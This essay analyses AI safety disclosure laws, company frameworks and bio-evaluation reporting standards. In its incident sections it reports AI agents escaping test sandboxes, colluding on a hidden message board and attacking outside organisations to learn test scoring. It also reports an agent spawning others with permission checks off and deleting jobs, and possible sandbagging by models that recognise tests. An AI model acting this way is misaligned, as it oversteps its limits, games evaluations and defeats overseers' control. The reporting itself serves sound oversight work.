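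The Code's chapter on safety and security requires companies to send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must describe the model and justify its decision to release it, including the safety margin it left and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must document how it identified and analysed each risk, with evaluation results and random samples of the model's answers, and describe its safeguards and their limits. It must also include reports from outside evaluators or, if it had no outside evaluators, explain why.

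This is much closer to the full reasoning behind Heron's release. For instance, officials reading random samples from the first biology test would see that most of Heron's wrong answers were refusals, even if the company never pointed this out. SB 53 does not require the company to show those answers to anyone outside it.

Signatories publish a summary of the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary should describe the results and safeguards in general terms, and companies may remove commercial secrets and details that would make the safeguards less effective. The European public is therefore not guaranteed even a summary of the detailed report that officials receive. California does guarantee the public a document, but it contains little detail, and officials there receive little more about released models.

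The Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, for example through deception or personalised targeting of large populations. A propaganda campaign written by Heron would fit this definition. Emotional dependence is harder to classify, because a chatbot can encourage it without anyone planning it. But signatories must also look for other risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so a company that ignored strong evidence of mass dependence would need to justify doing so. The cyber category also includes help for human attackers, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

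### Who checks the report?

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but it gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Heron's maker could publish much the same report in both states, so the New York law will make little difference to what a careful reader can learn about Heron.

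Audits would make more difference. A requirement for independent audits, starting in 2030, was removed from California's SB 53 before it passed. Illinois SB 315 calls for them every year. An auditor could check whether Heron's novice trial happened as described, and whether public safety was the company's real reason for blacking out a paragraph. In most cases a yearly audit would come too late to stop a bad release, but a company that expects one has less reason to assume that nobody will check.

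Two more California bills deal with auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in court. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. Both bills address a weakness in audit laws, which is that an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may not want to find many problems. But legal protection for certified models could make this worse if developers can choose the most lenient certifier.

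The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described it as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The accord has no legal force, and outsiders can't learn how a company's internal controls are working unless somebody reports on them.

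### What companies promise on their own

Some company promises go further than the law. Since version 3.0, a rewrite from February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied on periodic risk reports and a public roadmap of planned safety work. In the reports, Anthropic publishes its assessment of some internal models, which SB 53 would let it send to the state in confidence. Anthropic also weighs risks against benefits, which SB 53 does not require.

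OpenAI's main promises are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three areas of dangerous ability, including biology and chemistry. For major releases, the company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model crosses the "High" threshold, OpenAI will also describe the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property.

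Security is one gap in disclosure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, complained that the public could see little of how OpenAI protects its systems and called for the company to share the results of attempted break-ins. This matters for Heron too, because readers who know nothing about the company's security can't judge how likely the weights are to be stolen.

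Another gap opened in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The company therefore no longer has to test for this risk before release or publish the results. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from dealing with it.

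In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which restores part of the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped from its main framework only about a year earlier. The European list of harms probably led OpenAI to include it, which is some evidence that a legal list can change what a company assesses.

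Writing a separate document for the law could weaken the voluntary promises. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", and a company could argue that this means only the document it wrote to comply with the law. That argument might fail, because the statute defines a framework broadly enough to include almost any written procedure for managing catastrophic risk. A company that misdescribes its voluntary policy could still break the ban on misleading statements. Until a court decides, it is unclear how many of the more ambitious promises are enforceable.

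They may also change soon. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra in *Path to Astra* as the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

### Has anyone broken the rules?

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaching its Preparedness Framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project said this rating meant the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research,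 and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked that autonomy, though it admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

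OpenAI may always have intended this reading. But a company that clarifies a rule in the same document as the results can choose the reading that allows the release, much as Heron's maker could have raised its pass mark after the trial. SB 53 increases the temptation to do this, since a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the rating. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

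A much larger case began in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while missing or ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

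OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that the figure of 80 is OpenAI's own count of instances of lost control, not of confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

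Bonta's two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still be part of that claim. But the older laws are easier to apply to the facts. The agents attacked during testing, before any release that would have required a transparency report, and an attack that injured nobody would probably count as a critical safety incident only under the provision on deceptive models. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. It is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

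Private groups have also turned to the unfair competition law, since only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The non-profits rely heavily on the defendants' own warnings, including a statement in Anthropic's filing for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Companies that feared their frank warnings would be used against them in a lawsuit were right to worry, although a judge may well decide that such a warning doesn't prove unfair conduct.

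Other authorities are investigating or suing. Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026) reports that a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. At least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. These suits come closest to addressing the emotional harms that SB 53 leaves out, but they begin after people have suffered, and none depends on a published risk assessment.

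SB 53 may change. Federal law could override it, and Trump has already signed an executive order aimed at blocking state rules on AI safety. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The statute doesn't require the department to reconsider the definition of catastrophic risk.

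## What have companies published so far?

The best recent count of published safety tests covers China. SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), The Indian Express reported. Only nine models (1.1%) had a result available by launch day. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

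SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, not general claims that a company had tested its model for safety. Results from almost any kind of safety test qualified, including tests of toxicity, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A single toxicity score would have been enough, even though toxicity tests don't cover pathogens. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with general claims.

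The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because the 857 releases go back to 2021 and must include many models too weak to help anyone build a weapon. A company that released twenty sizes of one model and tested only the largest would score 5%. It is more worrying that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. These developers may have run such tests privately, but outsiders have no way to know.

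SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably do better, since they have published reports for some of their major launches, but the 3.6% figure doesn't show how much better.

### What the two indices measure

Researchers at Stanford publish an annual index that scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. The 13 companies formed three clusters, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15, and IBM scored highest (Stanford University, 2025). Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

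Some of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers revised their indicators for the first time since 2023, adding some on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but still concludes that individual companies have become much less transparent. That is plausible for Meta, since adding other companies can't lower its score, although the new indicators may explain part of its drop.

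The index is also a poor guide to risk assessments because it covers everything from training data to economic impact. Companies are most secretive about training data and computing power, so a developer could publish excellent biological tests and still score badly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. These four developers averaged around five times as many points as the other nine on the part of the index about how companies build their models. This may only mean that business customers ask more questions about training data.

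The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it grades how safely companies behave as well as what they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents about nine companies until 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they saw fit. After the institute averaged their grades, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

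One of the six areas, "Information Sharing", measures more than disclosure. It covers incident reporting and whether companies publish the instructions they give their models, but also their position on AI regulation, whether they endorsed a 2025 statement about superintelligence and whether they answered the institute's own survey. A company that disagreed with the institute's politics could lose marks without hiding anything. The "Risk Assessment" area is more useful here. Its indicators are dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, uplift trials with people, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report vulnerabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four an F.

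These grades depend on the judgement of seven reviewers, but the gap between the top three companies and the rest is large enough that other reviewers would probably have found it too. The seven didn't think even the top three were doing well.

### Three reports that came late or never

In 2025 even leading developers sometimes released a model without a report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March and published the model's first model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental, but this is a weak excuse because people could still use the model for harm during those three weeks.

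OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That claim may have been true, and a model weaker than its predecessors adds little risk. But readers had to take OpenAI's word for it, when a one-page comparison with an older model would have shown whether it was right.

xAI took the longest of the companies that did eventually publish. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, describing it as the most intelligent model in the world, and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. If the claim was even roughly right, Grok 4 was exactly the kind of model that needed a report on its first day.

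All three companies did better with later flagship models. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025. In November, Google published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework, and xAI released a model card with Grok 4.1. Since SB 53 began to apply in January 2026, OpenAI can no longer skip a report on a model above the law's computing threshold just by saying that the model isn't at the frontier.

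### Five American companies compared

The five largest American developers all now have a safety framework, and METR listed them among the twelve companies with one in December 2025. They differ more in what they publish about actual models and events. The gaps and grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, except for the gap in Anthropic's risk reports, which reviewers of the August edition pointed out.

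| Company | Main public documents | Severe risks covered | A notable gap | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework, system cards, periodic risk reports, misuse and incident reports | Biological and chemical weapons, misalignment, automated AI research | No chapter on cyberattacks in the risk reports | C+ |
| OpenAI | Frameworks, system cards, misuse and incident reports | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Assesses risks from internal use after broad internal use has begun | C+ |
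| Google DeepMind | Framework, model cards, technical reports | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misalignment | Unclear who can halt a release without the executives' agreement | C+ |
| Meta | Framework, model cards | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No way of auditing whether it follows its framework | D+ |
| xAI | Framework, model cards | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | No data on AI research ability, and crossing a threshold doesn't trigger a decision | D- |

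Biological risk gets the most consistent coverage. Societal harm gets the least, since only Google DeepMind covers manipulation in its main framework.

Anthropic's risk reports, surprisingly, have no cyber chapter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a close reading by a security blogger, found no formal rating for offensive cyber, even though events involving cyberattacks prompted more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else. Mowshowitz also thought it odd to leave cyber out of the core threats. He understood the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thought Anthropic had to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does test cyber ability and discuss it elsewhere, so anyone who read only the risk report would underestimate how much the company knows.

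Other companies also split their evidence across documents. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table of each company's tests, cites four pages of a system card and three pages of a separate technical report for Google DeepMind's cyber challenges. Readers need both documents to learn that the challenges tested reconnaissance, tool development, tool use and operational security.

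Most of these documents describe a model at release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published a good deal about what went wrong afterwards, and some of it changed the conclusions of their earlier assessments.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic published its second periodic risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July. Most journalists led with the report's higher rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Constantin argued in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that a disclosure in the report's fourth section was more serious.

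In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 they didn't cover the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that, before April 2026, such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

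The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. When Anthropic found the mistake, it therefore had no list of suspicious conversations to check and had to search the raw transcripts.

Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. According to the French technology site Clubic, staff read the 62 by hand, along with a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

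This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. By Anthropic's own account, a red-teaming job would have been a good way for an attacker to get in, since asking dangerous questions was part of the work. If any of the unread transcripts came from vendors' employees, the review was least thorough where an attacker would have been hardest to spot. Sonnet may also have missed some harmful conversations, which nobody would then have read.

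Anthropic also argued that serious help with a weapon takes repeated conversations over weeks, so missing a few exchanges would matter less. Mowshowitz replied that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems, and that a single conversation could solve one of them. In Heron's novice trial, for instance, one good explanation of a failed experiment might let a novice finish rather than stop. Neither side has much direct evidence, but Anthropic's safeguards are supposed to work even if Mowshowitz is right.

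Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible" and kept its rating for novel ones at "low". Its main reason, more than the 62 transcripts, was that it had missed the gap for almost a year and so thought there was a higher chance of similar gaps it hadn't found. That reasoning seems right. The February report came out while the classifiers were still off for these contractors, so its "very low" rating relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

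The public learned of the gap four months after it closed and fifteen months after it opened. Outsiders could hardly have discovered it. The UK's AI Security Institute or an academic could have attacked the public version of Claude for all eleven months it was open and found the classifiers working normally. There was also no known victim to complain.

The same report describes other failures that only an insider could have revealed. In April 2026, contractors at a data-labelling company exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the access within 90 minutes. In another case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and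 one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents, as rud.is notes, and the company found out only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Anthropic also withheld a good deal. It redacted the caveats on six of the ten security measures that protect its model weights, without identifying which six. It left out the specific weaknesses in its monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. It also blacked out one incident completely. Before publication, Anthropic had given a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to review the section on misalignment. Claude objected that a summary of this incident could have been published safely, and Anthropic called its criticisms legitimate. In the first risk report,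 from February, Anthropic redacted both the title and the contents of an appendix. Some of these redactions are easy to defend, but a reader can't tell whether the hidden incident was worse than the ones Anthropic described.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, released on 10 September 2026, describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). The cases cover seven areas, including fraud and conventional weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, the five biological cases were the first that any private company had made public.

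The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developers had built a way to send questions to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

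In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanging thousands of messages with Claude. Stronger safeguards on newer models had limited the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that they provided mostly clerical help. In the third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to understand how to weaken the virus.

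The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program to improve on them, with the stated goal of finding painkillers and other drugs. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe the substances only vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's classifiers let most of this work through by design, because they were meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction.

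These users were working scientists, and Anthropic explicitly doesn't assert that any of them meant harm. It banned several accounts for getting around its regional restrictions, which breaks its rules whatever the user is researching. Calling the whole group "misuse" is therefore a little strong. A sceptic could also ask whether Anthropic would have been as suspicious of similar research at an American university.

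But the cases show a problem with threat models that, like Heron's, concern a novice. The people Anthropic found were skilled and had laboratories, institutional support and a plausible medical purpose. A classifier can't easily distinguish such people from vaccine developers. Anthropic concluded that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. The first case is also relevant to marginal risk, because the platform already had another company's model ready when Claude refused.

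Anthropic discovered at least two of the cases in May, so the public learned of them about four months later. Governments and other affected AI companies heard about the first case much sooner, after the initial investigation. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with details of the organisms and techniques. This protects scientists who may be innocent and keeps useful details from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether Anthropic interpreted the research correctly.

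The report's cases don't show how common such cases are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. Anthropic also reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Figures like this are more useful for judging frequency than more individual cases would be. Anthropic publishes others in its regular enforcement statistics. In the second half of 2025, it received about 52,000 appeals against bans and overturned about 1,700, which suggests that its bans are sometimes wrong.

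OpenAI also publishes regular reports on malicious use of its models, which the Future of Life Institute listed among the company's strengths. Readers of both companies' reports depend on the provider for almost all their information, because nobody else can see the conversations.

### How quickly companies report incidents

An attack on another organisation is harder to keep secret because the victim may notice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. METR released an independent investigation the same day.

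The public therefore already knew about the attack, but not why it had happened. Hugging Face could see intruders in its own systems, but OpenAI had the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI could have learned this without its records, and other developers who run similar tests need to know it.

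Six weeks is a reasonable time to wait for a detailed technical report, but far too long to wait before warning a victim, who may need to change passwords and trace stolen records. In a separate case, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. The Indian Express mentions the breach but doesn't say when it happened or when OpenAI told Australian officials. Those dates matter more than the publication date of any report, because patients can't protect themselves from a breach that their government hasn't heard about. An incident report should give the dates when the breach happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected.

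The public list of incidents may also be incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, OpenAI asked Congress in September to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Researchers then said OpenAI's own agents had used at least ten sites the company hadn't disclosed.

Anthropic had trouble finding its own incidents. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins until events at OpenAI prompted it to look. The review had also missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for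 signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search turned up the same four incidents.

Members of Congress weren't satisfied with Anthropic's answers. In a follow-up letter published by his office, Congressman Greg Casar complained that the company still hadn't fully explained whether anyone had warned it beforehand, or how one of its models had tried to obtain money and how close it came. He also asked whether the first three incidents were the only ones, and there was in fact a fourth.

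Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and much less time to disclose it. A legal deadline would have shortened only the time to disclosure. As The Next Web observes, every reporting duty begins when a company knows that something has happened, and Anthropic's search shows how much work finding out can take. A deadline alone may even reward companies that don't look hard, since they will have fewer incidents to report.

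## What should the biological and chemical part contain?

The biological and chemical part of a system card consists mostly of test scores. If Heron's maker reports a score of 71% on laboratory troubleshooting, readers can't interpret it without knowing who wrote the questions, what help Heron had and how a working biologist would score.

The reporting standard STREAM is probably the most detailed list of what readers need to know about such tests. McCaslin and colleagues based their draft on gaps they had noticed in earlier reports, then revised it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, five about the tests and one about the conclusions a company draws from them. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. It gets no points for facts that readers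 could find only in someone else's paper.

McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM version 1 and expected to update it, but that version still seems to be current. It is hard to tell how many developers use it. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), about a model for life scientists, follows several of the recommendations without mentioning STREAM.

### What a score would mean

STREAM's criteria on threat relevance require a company to connect each test to a threat model. The company must name the kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the model ability that would help the attacker, and explain why the test fairly measures that ability. It must also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether it chose those scores before running the test.

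McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that decides in advance that any score below 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test rules out expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and real laboratory work is harder than the test. A score above 60% proves much less, since the test is easy. On a very hard test, a high score is alarming, but a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. If a company doesn't disclose how hard its test is, readers may feel reassured that Heron scored only 45%, even if most biologists would score 20%.

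Sometimes a company doesn't know what a score would mean. In November 2026 OpenAI reported a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms without human steering. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not yet have "an indicative threshold" for concerning uplift. Readers therefore can't tell whether the result is worrying, but having no threshold is better than making one up after seeing the result.

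The company should also publish at least one question with a sample answer and say whether the question is typical. It can black out the dangerous parts. Even a heavily redacted question shows whether the test of "bioweapons knowledge" requires recalling a fact or planning a month of work.

### Who wrote the questions, and who marked them?

Nine of the 28 criteria concern how a company builds and marks its tests. The company should state how many questions the model answered and, if it used only part of a longer test, how it chose them. It should also describe the test's format and say who wrote and checked the answer key. Each of these details can change what a score means. If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and readers may wrongly conclude that it could still improve.

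Open-ended questions need a grader. For human graders, the company should give their number and qualifications, say whether they knew which answers came from a model, and report how often they agreed with each other. Many companies now use another AI model as the grader because experts are slow and expensive. A company that does this should name the grading model, disclose its instructions, and compare a sample of its marks with experts' marks. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automatic graders can recognise answers from their own family of models and mark them more generously. A grader can also be too strict. If Heron gives a correct quantity in different units from the answer key and gets no credit, readers will underestimate Heron's abilities.

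### What help did the model have?

The elicitation criteria address the problem that made Heron's first score misleading. A company must state which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were on, and list the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. If it tested an earlier version than it released, it should estimate how much the two differ. Otherwise, readers may take a half-trained model's score as the limit of what the released model can do.

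Outside testers sometimes explain clearly which version of a model they tested and which safeguards were active. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio states in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that it tested a "representative launch candidate" and that OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hazardous questions. However, a model may still refuse questions when the filters are off, so readers also need to know how many it refused.

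A model can sometimes score higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 model did so on two of the company's biological and chemical tests. The extra training that stops a model from refusing can make it slightly worse at other things. Companies should therefore test both versions and publish both scores.

STREAM dates from 2025, and none of its 28 criteria covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested. This omission matters more now that OpenAI has found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz noted that the newer models also did slightly worse on some of the biological tests, and worried that they might be underperforming on purpose, though he didn't claim to have evidence of this. A company that looks for such behaviour should report what it found beside the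 biological scores, because readers who see a small drop will otherwise assume that the model has become less capable.

### Averages, best runs and ranges

STREAM requires summary performance figures, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under different conditions. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that averages 47.3% over several runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and reaches 68.8% on its best run. The average rises to 52.6% with better supporting software, and to 63.7% when the testers also raise the computing budget and keep the best of five answers.

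If the company's threshold was 60%, it could truthfully publish only the 47.3% average and still mislead readers. The best run matters because one very good answer about a weapon may do more damage than many mediocre ones. But the best run can also exaggerate the danger, since a novice with five answers may not know which one to trust. Readers need both the average and the best result, and an explanation of how the testers picked the best.

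The interval helps readers compare models. If Heron scores 47% and its predecessor scored 44%, and each figure could easily be off by five points, readers can't tell from the scores whether Heron is more dangerous.

### Better than whom?

STREAM's last group of criteria about the tests covers baselines, the scores with which the model's are compared. If a company compares its model with people, it should say how many took the test, what they knew, how it recruited and motivated them, how well they did, and whether their version of the test differed from the model's. If a report says only that Heron "outperformed experts", readers can't tell whether the result is alarming, because "expert" can mean a virologist with twenty years in the laboratory or a doctoral student in a neighbouring field.

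The human groups used for comparison are often small, so their average scores are uncertain. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, experts average 62%, with an interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scores 58% is therefore below the experts' average but not clearly worse than experts.

For some tests, existing software is a more sensible baseline than human performance. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card, OpenAI describes a DNA design test that compares the model with a free program that already does the job. OpenAI decided that the model would have to beat the program 80% of the time to show significant ability, and it fell well short. This comparison measures what the model adds to tools that anyone can download. In another test, the model has to find the one working protein among five candidates. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but OpenAI set the threshold for concern at 50%. The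 card gives the reason for the higher figure, which lets readers judge it. A biological project has many steps, and errors accumulate. Someone who succeeds at each of five steps half the time will finish only about 3% of projects.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) uses STREAM to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies were not breaking any standard they had accepted. Newer models have long since replaced the three models, so the comparison is now useful mainly as a record of what the more open companies considered normal at the time.

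For most tests, two of the three researchers independently judged each criterion. All three then discussed the disagreements and occasionally settled one by vote. They sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. They didn't assess red-teaming or trials with people, which STREAM doesn't cover. All three had also helped write STREAM, so the comparison reflects their own view of what reports should contain. Other experts might have considered some of the criteria less important.

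Their summary counts 23 criteria, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives that apply only to certain kinds of test. Eight of these were fully satisfied by at least one of the three reports, and 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one. The reports satisfied far fewer for any single test. Counting partly satisfied criteria, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of the 23 that applied, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

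No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these. None of the companies gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated specifically what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested memory or planning.

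Many of the other gaps would have been easy to fix, because one company had often published what another left out. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it was also the only one to leave out human scores.

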